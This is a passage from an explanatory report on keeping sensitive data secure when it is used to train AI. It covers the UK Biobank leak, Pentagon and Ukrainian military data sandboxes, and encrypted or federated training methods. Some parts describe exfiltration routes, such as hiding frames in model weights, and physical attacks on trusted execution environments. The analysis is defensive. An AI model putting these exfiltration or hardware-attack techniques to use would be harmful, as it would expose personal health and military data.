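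Only people named in the permit may enter, each under an individual identity, and they may see only the data the permit covers. The environment must keep logs of access and activity for at least a year. The public body must review what users ask to download and may release only non-personal data, such as anonymised statistics. It must also ensure that the records are deleted within six months of the permit's expiry. The European Commission has until March 2027 to set the detailed technical requirements.

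The regulation makes egress review compulsory but doesn't specify whether a trained model counts as non-personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, concluded in December 2024 that this depends on the model, and that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood of anyone extracting those data from it is insignificant. Someone would have to show this for the heart-attack model with tests like those in SACRO-ML, and a cautious public body might well refuse to release it.

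Britain, which is outside the EU, has turned to guidance. On 23 April 2026, a minister promised guidance on controlling data from research studies (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In July, the Department of Health and Social Care published *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), which sets expectations for how approved users receive genomic data.

### How records left UK Biobank's platform

The minister was speaking about UK Biobank, whose sandbox had every step except the egress review. On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank to say that its data were for sale on Xianyu, Alibaba's consumer marketplace. Staff found more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered help with analysis, or statistics that anyone can download for free. Three appeared to offer participants' records, and one of these advertised data on all 500,000 volunteers.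 UK Biobank's existing controls for detecting its data in public places had not flagged any of the listings.

UK Biobank believes that the records in all three cases came out through the isolated platform, not from copies that researchers had downloaded before 2024. In August 2024 it had marked every file it supplied on the platform as non-downloadable. Researchers could still download their own results, and no person or program checked what those files contained. The block did not carry over to new files, so someone could open a protected file, alter it, save it as a result and download it.

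This account is probably right but not fully proven. UK Biobank relies heavily on what the hospitals told it, and one of the projects also held older downloads. In another case, the identifiers in the seller's screenshot belonged to one hospital's project, but the dataset the seller supplied came from a different project, and nobody has explained why. When the committee reported in June, UK Biobank was still working through the platform's logs.

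Early official descriptions of the incident were somewhat misleading. A minister told the House of Commons that it was a "legitimate download" by an accredited organisation, not a cyber-attack, according to Parallel Parliament's *UK Biobank Data* (2026). The institutions were accredited and nobody had to break in, but two of the hospitals blamed borrowed accounts, and the contract forbade passing on the records.

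The gap was already known when the listings came to light. A month earlier, in March 2026, *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026), by the medical privacy campaign group medConfidential, noted that the platform was running "seemingly without output checking". UK Biobank had been working on a specification for an automated check since March 2025, and that year it agreed with the government and NHS England to keep general practitioners' records off the platform until the check was in place. So the people in charge considered the platform too prone to leaks for those records, yet they kept it open for the hospital diagnoses and other health data already on it.

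Cost partly explains the delay. UK Biobank estimated that manual checks would require more than 80 full-time staff, or about one for every 350 of the 28,582 researchers it had to notify when it suspended the platform. The automated check combines an airlock that holds outgoing files with AI software that selects which of them a person must examine. UK Biobank expected the software to be ready between April and June 2027.

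Going without the review also disrupted research. UK Biobank closed the platform on 23 April, which stopped analyses mid-run. Researchers complained of missed thesis deadlines and said funding milestones were at risk. UK Biobank first expected to reopen in early May and later planned a phased return from September, its chief executive, Collins, told researchers in *UKB-RAP*. On 22 October he said that an independent security firm had cleared the platform, but approval from the government and the health service's data controllers was still pending, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026). The new version will have manual checks on outgoing files, compulsory two-factor login and limits on data transfers, SC Media reports.

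### The Pentagon's plan for classified data

The Pentagon plans a similar arrangement for military secrets. Companies such as OpenAI or xAI would train copies of their models on classified data in accredited data centres, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, which company staff could see only with security clearance. The result would be military versions of commercial models, according to OODA Loop's *The Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*, which relays a report by MIT Technology Review.

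AI models already read classified documents. In May 2026 the Pentagon had deals with seven technology companies to use their AI on classified systems (Associated Press, *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI*, 2026). A model can answer questions about a document without being trained on it. Software searches a protected library and gives the model the relevant passages along with the user's question, and the model's weights don't change. Fortune (2026) describes government systems that work this way, which separates what a model learned in training from what it looks up. The data holder can check at every search whether the user may see a document, and can later remove it from the library.

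Training gives up that control because surveillance reports and battlefield assessments would shape the same set of weights, and nobody could reliably remove one report without retraining the model. An analyst with clearance for one programme might receive answers that draw on another. The Pentagon could train a separate model for each group of cleared users, but each would learn from less data, and the military would have to maintain them all.

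In one respect, the Pentagon has an easier task than a health data holder. A university team usually wants to take its model out of the environment, but a military model can stay on classified networks, where its weights can be protected as strictly as the most secret document used to train it. The company's engineers will still leave with know-how, and some of it would be useful in its commercial products.

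## Ukraine's battlefield-data platforms

Ukraine already provides sandboxed access to combat footage, as the Pentagon plans to do with classified reports. In 2026 it opened two sandboxes, Brave1 Dataroom and Avengers Labs, to weapons developers, agreed to admit British companies and the Danish armed forces, and then decided to merge the two platforms. The government used to be much more guarded. In December 2024 the defence ministry declined to discuss Avengers, the system it then used to collect video from drones and security cameras, with Hunder, a Reuters journalist. It had previously said only that the system spotted 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week.

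### From Brave1 Dataroom to Avengers Labs

Brave1 Dataroom opened in January 2026, according to CEPA, a US think-tank. It let developers train models on ordinary and thermal images of aerial targets, above all the Shahed, an Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia launches in large numbers. The aim was to build interceptor drones that find and destroy Shaheds by themselves. According to the Ukrainian defence ministry's announcement, *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*, the platform was created by Brave1, a Ukrainian defence innovation cluster, with two ministries, the armed forces, a military intelligence research institute and Palantir, the US data-analysis company whose software it runs on. Applicants had to pass a security check, but the ministry did not explain in the announcement what the check involved.

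More than 100 Ukrainian companies soon had access to Brave1 Dataroom (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*). LB.ua reports that by November developers had worked with more than 1,000 interception models on the platform but had trained fewer than half of them there.

On 12 March 2026, Ukraine's Cabinet of Ministers adopted Resolution No. 310, which provides the legal basis for a broader platform. Prime Minister Yulia Svyrydenko presented it as an experimental project, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Cabinet launches project providing access to battlefield data* (2026). According to the law firm Asters' *Defence Innovations, AI and Intellectual Property in the Defence Industrial Sector*, the defence ministry may let companies use its software to train, configure, test and assess AI models. The rules forbid direct access that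 would let someone extract, copy, transfer or publish the underlying footage. Using the platform therefore gives a company no right to the data. LB.ua gives the resolution's number as 31, but probably dropped a digit, since the ministry and Asters both give 310.

On 10 August the ministry announced that Ukrainian companies could use Avengers Labs and that the first of them had signed licences, Interfax-Ukraine reported. The platform comes from the ministry team that built DELTA, the battle-management system through which Ukrainian units share data from their drones and other sensors. Most of the training frames come from DELTA, and the ministry keeps adding more.

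The updates matter because the battlefield changes. CEPA points out that Russian crews fit cages, improvised armour and camouflage to their vehicles, so a model trained on older footage may no longer recognise a tank. A stolen copy of the dataset would therefore lose some value over time. The updates also give Ukraine some leverage over developers, since a company that breaks the rules could lose access to the new footage it needs to keep its models useful.

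### The British and Danish agreements

On 24 August President Volodymyr Zelenskyy and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, signed a declaration in Kyiv that was to make Britain the platform's first foreign partner. In the UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent*, the two countries agree to respect each other's control of their data, to maintain safeguards on data, intellectual property and exports, and to work on "joint assurance", which they do not define. They would share the results with other allies only by mutual agreement. The declaration is not legally binding, so any enforceable terms must be in the access agreements and licences, which neither government appears to have published.

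In return, Britain offers the help of its universities, researchers and technology companies, according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning*. The partnership began with pilot projects involving three British firms, Sintela, Mind Foundry and Skyral. One project uses Ukrainian data to turn buried fibre-optic cables into sensors that guard military bases. The British government says the system will protect bases from protesters as well as spies, and that airports, prisons and railways might use it later. Data that Ukraine collected while fighting an invasion could therefore help to police civilians in Britain. Britain is also considering using the data for "decision support and target identification", according to a defence source quoted in Rozouvan (2026), *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*.

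These arrangements do not cover everything Ukraine has shared. According to Livingstone, Ukraine had already given allies training data from combat, and the British deal added access to the platform itself. If those allies received copies of the data, a ban on downloads from Avengers Labs does not control those copies.

On 25 September the British defence ministry invited companies to apply for up to 12 places, though later press reports often gave the number as exactly 12. According to LB.ua, the competition is for models that help drones operate when they lose contact with their operators or with satellite navigation. Proposals must satisfy both the British and Ukrainian defence ministries.

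This choice of task largely determines where the weights end up. A drone that has lost contact with its operator cannot send images to a model on a distant server, so it has to carry the model on board. Britain and Ukraine are therefore asking for models that have to leave the sandbox to be used, which makes them much harder to control after training.

Denmark joined in November, according to LB.ua. The defence ministers, Yevhenii Khmara and Jeppe Bruus, signed a letter of intent to work together on battlefield data, and Ukraine's ministry signed an access agreement with a defence AI centre under the Danish armed forces command. Denmark may train its own models on the platform and use the results in its defence systems, but it does not get direct access to the dataset. Because a military body holds the access, Ukraine has fewer private employees to worry about than under the British arrangement,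 although Danish companies and research institutes may join later.

The same month, Brave1 announced that Avengers Labs would become the main platform for military AI training and absorb the Dataroom. Developers who want to continue their work on Shaheds can move to Avengers Labs under the procedure in Resolution No. 310. With a single platform, developers have only one system to learn and the government can apply one set of rules, but an intruder could also gain more from a single break-in. Brave1 did not explain what would happen to the Dataroom's copy of the data or to Palantir's role.

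### Who gets in, and what they give in return

Avengers Labs excludes companies whose owners, ultimate beneficiaries or managers have ties to Russia. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence also turns away companies that own businesses in Russia, are under Ukrainian or international sanctions, or operate in occupied territory. Ukrainian applicants generally need an existing link to the defence sector, such as a state defence contract or a place on the register of bidders. They send a letter with supporting documents, and the ministry has 30 days to review it.

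The question about ultimate beneficiaries closes the ownership gap in the proposals for biological data. But the published criteria describe a check before access is granted, with no mention of another if the company changes owners. Subcontractors are another possible weakness. According to Asters, each access agreement must state whether a company may use them, but it is unclear from the summary whether they go through the same screening. A hostile intelligence service might find it easier to place an engineer with a small subcontractor than to set up a convincing arms company.

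Foreign defence authorities need an international treaty or an access agreement with Ukraine. The resolution bars authorities from Russia, states on Ukraine's list of offshore zones, states with serious weaknesses in fighting money laundering and terrorist financing, and states to which the European Union restricts arms transfers. Much of this list concerns finance, but a government that regulates its banks well can still misuse a target detector. The EU criterion is more relevant, because the EU has imposed arms embargoes over the repression of civilians, for example in Myanmar.

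British companies selected by their own government must also wait for Ukraine to complete its export-control procedures. This step makes sense because the resolution counts AI models, databases and software developed in the project as military goods. But it happens before training, when officials can assess the company and its proposal, although nobody knows how capable the finished model will be. Asters writes that international transfers of such products remain subject to export control, which suggests that Ukraine could check again when a model is transferred. Neither government has said whether Ukraine will do this second check.

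Companies get the data free in return for giving Ukraine's armed forces the software licences described earlier, according to UNIAN, one of several outlets relaying a New York Times report. Asters confirms that Ukrainian companies pay nothing, but under the resolution, whether a user pays is set in each agreement, so foreign companies could in principle get different terms. The ministry's announcements in March and August did not mention the licence requirement.

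This is a good deal for Ukraine because its soldiers can use a detector that a British company may have spent months improving. It also reduces the temptation to sell the footage itself, which would bring in money only once and create a copy that Ukraine could never get back. But every successful project leaves both the developer and the Ukrainian army with the resulting model, and a foreign government may also obtain it.

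### Does the licence protect human rights?

According to the New York Times, the licence agreements contain no separate provisions on human rights. Ukrainian officials reportedly consider the governments receiving access responsible for complying with the Geneva Conventions and other treaties. The Ukrainian news site Slovo i Dilo (2026) and the Vietnamese newspaper Tien Phong repeat this, but both rely on the same article and so do not confirm it independently.

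The best available check on the report is Asters' list of the terms each agreement must contain. It includes the territory and duration of use, confidentiality, monitoring, liability, disputes and subcontractors, but nothing on human rights or the laws of war. This suggests the report is probably right, but the list may not be exhaustive and individual agreements could go further. Nobody outside the arrangement can be certain without seeing the licences.

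Britain and Denmark are bound by the Geneva Conventions whatever a software licence contains, but a suitable clause would give Ukraine a remedy of its own. It could suspend a company whose detector was used in attacks on civilians, or sue it for breach of contract. Without the clause, Ukraine would have to rely on the company's government to act, or find some other breach, such as use outside the agreed territory. A claim based on territory might also fail, because the limit applies to the company's use of the platform and may not cover models already exported from it.

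There is also no specific treaty on autonomous weapons for such a clause to cite. At United Nations talks in Geneva, the United States and Russia opposed a binding requirement for "meaningful human control" over lethal autonomous systems, according to Slovo i Dilo. Ukraine is fighting for survival and has little reason to slow its partners down while larger powers decline to accept limits. Still, it would lose almost nothing by including a general clause on the laws of war, since its partners already accept those laws.

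### How companies use the platform

A company first decides what its weapon should detect, then assembles a training set from thousands or tens of thousands of images of that kind of target, according to UNIAN. The platform sorts its material into categories such as tanks in winter, trucks at night and Russian drones seen through thermal cameras. This sorting suits a data holder who wants to give each developer only what it needs. A Ukrainian drone specialist told CEPA that a company building Shahed interceptors needs images of Shaheds from many angles but has no use for images of trenches.

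The ministry anonymises and delays the frames before companies can use them, but it has not said how long the delay lasts or what anonymising an image involves. Even if the coordinates are removed from a file, a distinctive bridge or church in the background can reveal where a drone was flying.

Companies cannot download the footage, and Slovo i Dilo reports that they cannot watch it directly either. If so, the design resembles OpenSAFELY and has the same drawback for work on images, because developers who cannot see the data struggle to diagnose a model's mistakes. The ministry has not said whether developers can view samples or ask its staff to examine errors for them.

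The company judges the model by its false alarms and missed targets. Once the results are good enough, engineers can load the model into the fire-control computer of a drone, a ground robot or a naval drone. A soldier then selects one of the platform's categories, such as "tanks", from a menu, launches the drone and leaves it to search. Most AI drones in use still need a human pilot to confirm the target before they strike, although both Russia and Ukraine have used a small number of fully autonomous ones.

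Hosting the platform on a cloud service abroad protects the data from Russian missiles, and encrypting it makes stolen disks useless without the keys. Encrypted storage does not mean that the metrics are also encrypted. Neither the ministry nor any of the press accounts describes training on encrypted frames, or false-alarm or missed-target rates that only a chosen party can read. The available descriptions fit an ordinary sandbox with encrypted storage.

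### What the published figures mean

Most of the figures about Avengers Labs come from the ministry that runs it or from companies that use it.

| Figure | What it describes | Who claims it |
|---|---|---|
| More than 5 million | Labelled frames on the platform | Ukraine's Ministry of Defence |
| About 30 | Ukrainian companies that train models there | The ministry, through LB.ua; the New York Times, through UNIAN |
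| More than 100,000 a month | Drone video streams that the ministry's own detector analyses | Ukraine's Ministry of Defence |
| 70% | Share of enemy targets that this detector finds in real time | Ukraine's Ministry of Defence |
| Under 5% | False alarms during the training of one company's model | The head of that company, through Fakti.bg |

Outlets that relayed the New York Times article disagree about what the 5 million items on the platform are. UNIAN and Slovo i Dilo write of videos, while Fakti.bg has videos in its headline but frames in its text. Glavcom, a Ukrainian news site that used both the newspaper and the ministry as sources, mentions videos and frames at the top of its article and annotated frames further down.

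The 5 million figure almost certainly counts still frames rather than videos. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, which built the dataset, consistently describes it that way, and in March it said the frames came from tens of thousands of combat flights. If there were 50,000 flights, each would have supplied an average of 100 items, which is plausible for frames but not for separate videos. The platform probably contains video as well, since UNIAN describes raw footage of drones chasing soldiers.

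The distinction between videos and still frames greatly affects the size of the dataset. A ten-second video at 30 frames a second contains 300 images, so 5 million such videos would contain 1.5 billion. A leaked video would also reveal much more than a still frame about how a pilot approached the target.

The 70% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how the ministry counted the targets its detector missed. Somebody must have found those targets another way, perhaps by labelling test frames by hand. If so, the figure describes performance on those frames, and the detector could do worse in fog or against a newly camouflaged vehicle. The ministry also gives no false-alarm rate, and a detector can find every target if it flags enough other objects too. At 100,000 streams a month, even one false alarm per stream would leave operators with more than 3,000 a day to dismiss.

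The company's figure of under 5% has the opposite problem, because nobody has reported how many targets its model missed. Accounts also differ on which errors the figure includes. Slovo i Dilo describes it as a rate of false positives (alarms with no target present), while UNIAN uses a term that it has just applied to false detections and missed targets together. The claim is considerably stronger if the figure covers both. Either way, the figure comes from training, not combat, and cannot be compared with the ministry's 70%, which measures something else. No outside body appears to have published a test of either model.

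Even a reliable figure from Ukraine might not apply elsewhere. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think-tank, doubts the data will be as useful in conflicts with other weapons and equipment, according to Slovo i Dilo. The British and Danish armed forces would need to test their models on other terrain before relying on them.

### Safeguards that nobody has described

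Ukraine and its partners have described at length who may enter the platform, but have said very little about what happens to the code and models that pass through it. They do not say whether anyone reviews a company's training program before it runs. Without a review, a program could copy frames into a results file or hide them in the weights with the last-byte trick described earlier. The 10 megabytes in that example would hold about 200 compressed images of 50 kilobytes each, and a spy could choose the 200 most revealing of the 5 million.

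They also do not mention a limit on how often a company may test its models. Someone who submits thousands of slightly different models and sees a detailed score for each may learn more about the hidden test frames than a single score would reveal.

The most important omission from officials' accounts is a check on model weights before they are released. Officials in both countries stress that companies cannot download the dataset, but a similar restriction did not stop UK Biobank's records from getting out. Avengers Labs exists to produce models for use outside the platform, and no official has said who examines them first, what tests they must pass or whether the ministry can refuse to release one.

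Finally, there is no sign of an independent audit. According to Asters, each access agreement must include terms for monitoring compliance, so the ministry probably does some checking itself. Britain has promised joint assurance, which might mean a second check on compliance but might equally mean testing whether the weapons work. An outside auditor would also be free of commercial interests. Fakti.bg reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, who oversaw the development of Avengers Labs as defence minister, has since created a fund that aims to bring a fully autonomous AI weapon to the battlefield next year, and that its investors include Palantir's head, Alex Karp.

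Ukraine has good reasons to keep some of these details secret during the war, since a description of the egress review would help Russian intelligence get around it. But it could let a trusted outsider inspect the platform and publish only a short verdict. Partners could insist on this before entrusting their own models, which are also valuable, to a platform that Ukraine controls.

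## Training on encrypted or distributed data

A data holder can encrypt files in storage and in transit, but neither step protects them during ordinary training. To multiply a pixel's brightness by a weight, the computer needs the actual brightness, so it must decrypt the video frame and hold it in memory, where anyone with enough control over the machine can read it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) includes in this group whoever runs the server's operating system, another customer on the same server and anyone with physical access to it. Ukraine's combat footage, reportedly in encrypted storage on a foreign cloud, appears to have the same weakness.

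Four methods are meant to close this gap. A trusted execution environment decrypts the data only inside a protected region of a processor. Federated learning sends the model to the data. Multi-party computation splits every number between computers so that none of them can read it alone, and homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on numbers that stay encrypted. The added time ranges from about a tenth of normal training time to most of an hour for a job that a laptop normally finishes in seconds.

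### Trusted execution environments

Suppose a data holder wants to train a tank detector on a cloud it does not trust. It uploads the frames in encrypted form and keeps the key. The developer's training program starts in a confidential virtual machine, a walled-off part of the server whose memory the processor encrypts with keys that the cloud operator never receives. The processor then produces an attestation, which is a fingerprint of the loaded software signed with a key that the processor's manufacturer vouches for. The data holder releases the key to the frames only if the fingerprint matches that of the program it approved. Where the training uses Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs), these supply their own attestation, and the hardware encrypts the traffic between the chips.

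The operator can still see how long the job runs and how much computing power it uses, but not the frames or the weights. The developer sees whatever the approved program sends out, which may be only the metrics or may include the finished model. Attestation therefore does not replace code review, because if the data holder approves a program that copies frames into a log, attestation will only confirm that this program is running. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026), a call for information from industry and researchers, seeks attestation that would also cover the model's weights, so that a data holder could check which model is running as well as which code.

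The protection slows training only modestly, even for large models. Asad and Grunseid trained a model with 41 billion weights on a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs. With the protection switched on, each training step took 15.8 seconds instead of 13.95, or 13% longer. Training slowed by 11% for a second model, which has about 43 billion weights but uses only some of them for each input. The slowdown rose to 24% when most of the arithmetic used an 8-bit number format, because each step was shorter and encryption took up more of it.

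The delay comes from encrypting the traffic between the GPUs, which each hold part of the model and exchange intermediate results many times during a step. In another common arrangement, each GPU holds a complete copy of the model and the GPUs combine their updates. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) focuses on that exchange of updates, which happens much more often than the loading of new data, and suggests changing how much the GPUs send at a time. Asad and Grunseid tested only one server, but the largest models need many. They warn that the protection blocks the fast direct route between GPUs in different servers, so their 13% figure may not hold for bigger jobs. The protection also disables some tools for diagnosing slow programs, because those tools could reveal protected data.

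Both authors work at Confidential.ai, so an independent measurement would be useful. They assumed the hardware was secure and measured only its overhead.

### Physical attacks on protected processors

In late 2025, researchers published three attacks that cast doubt on that security. All three use an interposer, a small circuit board between a server's processor and its memory. The attacker therefore needs physical access to a server, as a data-centre technician or someone in the supply chain would have.

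Battering RAM, an attack from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, uses a module that costs less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven. The module behaves normally at first, then redirects protected memory addresses to locations the attacker controls, which let the team extract sensitive information. The attack works on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory, and defeats protections from both Intel and AMD, The Hacker News (2025) reports. WireTap, an attack from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, also targets DDR4 servers. It reads memory traffic without altering it, and it recovered a key that Intel's hardware uses for attestation. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of equipment for the two attacks at $50 to $1,000.

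TEE.fail extends the attack to servers with the newer DDR5 memory. Earlier research had priced the necessary equipment at around $170,000, but the TEE.fail team built theirs for under $1,000, according to The Hacker News. They recovered secret keys from current Intel and AMD technologies, in some cases including attestation keys from fully updated machines. The attack exploits the chips' deterministic memory encryption, SC Media reports. The same content in the same place always looks the same when encrypted, so an observer can recognise repetitions without the key.

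A stolen attestation key is more useful to an attacker than the contents of one server's memory. The attacker can use it to sign a false statement that a machine is protected, and the data holder will then send its decryption key to that machine. SecurityWeek reports that the stolen keys also let an attacker run AI workloads without any protection while appearing to use Nvidia's protected mode. The attacker might not even have to enter the data centre, because they could buy a server, extract its key and use it to sign attestations for another machine. A data holder can make this harder by accepting attestations only from servers it has registered in advance, but then it has to trust whoever guards them.

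Neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue a fix for TEE.fail, according to SC Media. Both companies say their products are not designed to stop physical attacks, and Keysight notes that this has always been so. This is a serious problem for a data holder whose main worry is the cloud operator, since the operator has physical access to the machines. The products still help against a remote intruder, or an administrator who can log in but cannot open the server. A data holder that uses a foreign cloud would also need guards, cameras and locked cabinets to protect against physical attacks.

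Later work has not removed the weakness. The British programme behind the call for information, launched in January 2026, lists resistance to side channels among its possible research areas. Side channels are indirect signs, such as memory traffic, from which an observer can infer a secret. Asad and Grunseid's fast results, published later that year, come from a server that combines Intel's and Nvidia's protections, the combination that TEE.fail undermined.

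### Federated learning and secure aggregation

Federated learning lets data holders train a joint model without pooling their records. Ukraine, Britain and Denmark could use it to train a detector on footage from all three armies. A central server sends each country the current model. Each country trains it on its own footage and returns only the model update. The server averages the updates, applies the result to the model and sends out the new version for the next round.

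An update can reveal the data used to compute it. In the two-pixel example at the start of this reference, the pixels had brightness 1 and 0.5, and training changed the weights by 0.25 and 0.125, which is the same 2 to 1 ratio. Someone who saw only the update would know that the first pixel was twice as bright as the second, and so would have the whole picture apart from its overall brightness. Real updates are harder to interpret because they combine many frames and pass through many layers. But Zhu, Liu and Han showed in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019) that an attacker could recover detailed training images from updates computed on batches of up to eight images. The attacker needs the update and the model it applies to, and the central server has both. Larger batches make reconstruction harder but don't rule it out.

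Secure aggregation is meant to prevent this by letting the server learn only the sum of the updates. Suppose two hospitals have updates of 4 and 7 for the same weight. They secretly agree on a mask of 50, which the first hospital adds to its update and the second subtracts. The server receives 54 and −43, which add up to the correct total, 11. In *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data*, Rajabi and Toorani (2026) built such a system for recordings of brain activity and tested it with up to 70 simulated institutions.

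If a hospital loses its connection before sending its update, its partner's mask no longer cancels out, and the total is useless. To handle this, each hospital also adds a personal mask and gives pieces of the secrets behind both kinds of mask to several other hospitals. If a hospital drops out, enough of the others can help the server remove the leftover shared masks. If it stays, they help remove its personal mask instead. The server must never obtain both secrets for the same hospital, since it could then read that hospital's update. A dishonest server might try to get both by telling some hospitals that another hospital had dropped out and telling others that it had not. In the stricter version of the system, hospitals exchange signed confirmations to detect this, which takes extra time.

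Even a correctly computed total can reveal a participant's update. In the example with two hospitals, the first can subtract its own 4 from the total of 11 and learn that the other's update was 7. The method therefore needs more than two participants, and enough of them must not collude. The total for a particular weight also reveals a participant's update if only that participant's data affect the weight. *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) addresses this by withholding parts of the total to which too few participants contributed.

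The bigger proliferation problem is that every participant receives the new model in each round. The three armies in the example would keep their footage to themselves, but each army and the server's operator would have a working copy of a detector trained on all of it. Each participant can measure the model's performance on its own records, and the server receives whatever metrics the participants report. Rajabi and Toorani do not claim to stop anyone from extracting information from the finished model, or to stop a participant from sabotaging it with false updates. Masking makes false updates harder to spot.

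Each participant trains at normal speed, so the extra time comes from sending and combining the updates. Rajabi and Toorani's system uses 32-bit numbers, which take four bytes per weight. An update for a detector with 10 million weights would be 40 megabytes and take about a third of a second to upload at one gigabit per second. For a model with 41 billion weights, each update would be 164 gigabytes and take about 22 minutes to upload, so uploads for 1,000 rounds would take about 15 days. These estimates leave out the time to create and remove the masks.

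Participants can also hide updates with homomorphic encryption instead of masks. *Understanding the Resource Cost of Fully Homomorphic Encryption in Quantum Federated Learning* (2026) reports that encrypting about 2,000 of a model's numbers raised the median training time from 205 to 240 minutes. Most of the delay came from adding up the encrypted updates, while encrypting and decrypting took only a second or two each. A 10-million-weight detector has 5,000 times as many numbers, so this 17% increase is weak evidence of how much encrypting them all would slow training.

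### Multi-party computation

In multi-party computation, two or more computers train a model together on data that none of them can read. The simplest version uses secret sharing. To share the number 37, its owner picks a random number from 0 to 99, say 82, and calculates that adding 55 gives 37, because 82 + 55 = 137 and the method keeps only the last two digits (addition modulo 100). One computer receives 82 and the other receives 55. Neither number alone reveals anything about the original, since some second number could be added to 82 to give any result from 0 to 99, and the same is true of 55.

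The owner then splits 21 in the same way, into 90 and 31. The first computer adds its two shares, 82 and 90, to get 172, and drops the first digit to leave 72. The second adds 55 and 31 to get 86. They add these two results to get 158, and again drop the first digit to leave 58. This is the sum of 37 and 21, although neither computer saw either number.

Multiplication is much slower. To multiply 37 by 21, the computers must multiply each share of the first number by each share of the second and add up the four products. The first computer can work out 82 × 90 and the second 55 × 31. But 82 × 31 and 55 × 90 each need a share from both machines, and handing over a share would reveal the secret number, so the computers have to exchange disguised numbers instead. Training involves billions of multiplications, as well as divisions and comparisons that take several exchanges each.

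*SecP-Tuning* (2025) measures the burden for RoBERTa-large, a language model with roughly 350 million weights. When two parties adjusted all the weights, each iteration (one round of predicting and correcting) took about 10 minutes and 970 gigabytes of traffic. A thousand iterations would take about a week. The reported time is inconsistent with the stated network speed of 3 gigabits a second, at which sending that much data would take about 43 minutes. The network may have carried 3 gigabytes a second instead. The method would take far longer over a slower connection between two countries.

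The paper's own system is about 12 times faster and sends about a seventeenth as much data. It trains only a prompt, a short string of numbers placed in front of each input, and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The data owner also measures the errors and improves the prompt on its own machine, where it can use unencrypted numbers. This suits a cautious data owner because the developer's server never sees the trained prompt. But the model probably learns less than it would from full training, and the system would not help a developer who needs a complete detector to put on a drone.

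In ordinary multi-party training, the finished weights, like the data, exist only as shares. If the data holder runs one of the two computers, the developer cannot reconstruct the model or the metrics without the data holder's consent, but the data holder must supply half of the computing power. If it instead hires two outside companies to run the computers, it must trust them never to combine their shares, because two matching shares reveal the original number.

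The method's main weakness is that the fastest systems, including *SecP-Tuning*, assume that every participant follows the agreed steps and at most tries to learn from the data it handles. *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC* (2025) describes how a participant that controls one of the computers carrying out the training could secretly depart from those steps. It could damage the model or recover exact training records, with almost no risk that the others would notice. Stronger versions of multi-party computation make participants prove that they followed the rules, but are considerably slower. A data holder that suspects the developer of working for a hostile state would need one of these versions.

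### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption needs only one computer to do the training, and that computer never receives the key. In a toy version using the numbers above, the data holder encrypts 37 by adding a secret 45, which gives 82, and encrypts 21 by adding a secret 69, which gives 90. The developer's server adds 82 and 90, keeps only the last two digits, and returns 72. The data holder adds its two secrets the same way, which gives 14, and subtracts that from 72 to get 58, the sum of 37 and 21.

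This toy scheme cannot multiply two encrypted numbers, which training requires. Practical schemes can, but they add a little random noise to each number they encrypt, and the noise grows with every multiplication. Before the noise makes the result unreadable, the server has to refresh the encrypted numbers, a slow operation called bootstrapping. It also has to replace some common functions in the model with simpler ones that use only addition and multiplication.

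In *GPU-Accelerated Non-Interactive Encrypted Neural Network Training with Batched Diagonal Packing*, Mihara (2026) trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits in this way. The images had only 196 pixels and the network fewer than 7,000 weights. Ten passes over 4,800 images took about 49 minutes on a powerful consumer GPU, down from more than 40 hours in Mihara's earlier run on a conventional processor. An ordinary laptop could do the same job without encryption in seconds. The encrypted network recognised 90.35% of the test digits and its unencrypted equivalent 90.41%, so encryption had almost no effect on accuracy.

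At the speed of the GPU run, a single pass over 5 million images, the number of frames Ukraine has, would still take three and a half days. This estimate assumes images 14 pixels wide and a network far too small to detect a tank.

Training on encrypted data is also slow for language models. In *FELID*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted a model with two layers, compared with 24 in RoBERTa-large. The reported time of 650.6 seconds on one Nvidia H200 data-centre GPU was for a single batch of 16 short texts, although the abstract could give the impression that it was for the whole training run. Refreshing accounted for more than 60% of that time. At that rate, 10,000 texts would take nearly five days, and the five passes used in the accuracy tests would take more than three weeks. The method was still eight times faster than the best earlier one when the team ran both on the same hardware.

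*Towards Deep Encrypted Training* (2026) calls encrypted training of deeper networks "largely underexplored". Its system only makes predictions, which is easier than training, and needs about 8 seconds per image at best. At that rate, making one prediction for each of the 50,000 small training images in CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark dataset, would take more than four and a half days, not including the time needed to update the weights.

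In return, the data holder gets unusually complete control. In Mihara's system, the images, labels, weights and updates all stay encrypted, and only the key's owner can read the finished model or its accuracy. The server still has access to the network's design, batch size and timing. Zhang and colleagues encrypt less because their server already has the original language model. Their system hides only the client's data and what the model learns from them. In both cases, the developer can do all the training but cannot use the resulting file unless the data holder decrypts it. That would protect the capability as well as the records, but many developers would refuse such terms.

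The method is slow, and neither system can prove that the server did the calculation it was asked to do, so a dishonest server could return a ruined model. Mihara notes that once the data holder decrypts a model and hands it over, encryption no longer protects against attempts to infer the training data from it.

The methods put very different people in a position to read the data and the results:

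| Method | Who can read the records | Who can read the weights | Who can read the metrics | Whom the data holder must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted execution environment | The data holder; the approved program | Whoever the program sends them to | Whoever the program sends them to | The chipmaker and anyone who can reach the server |
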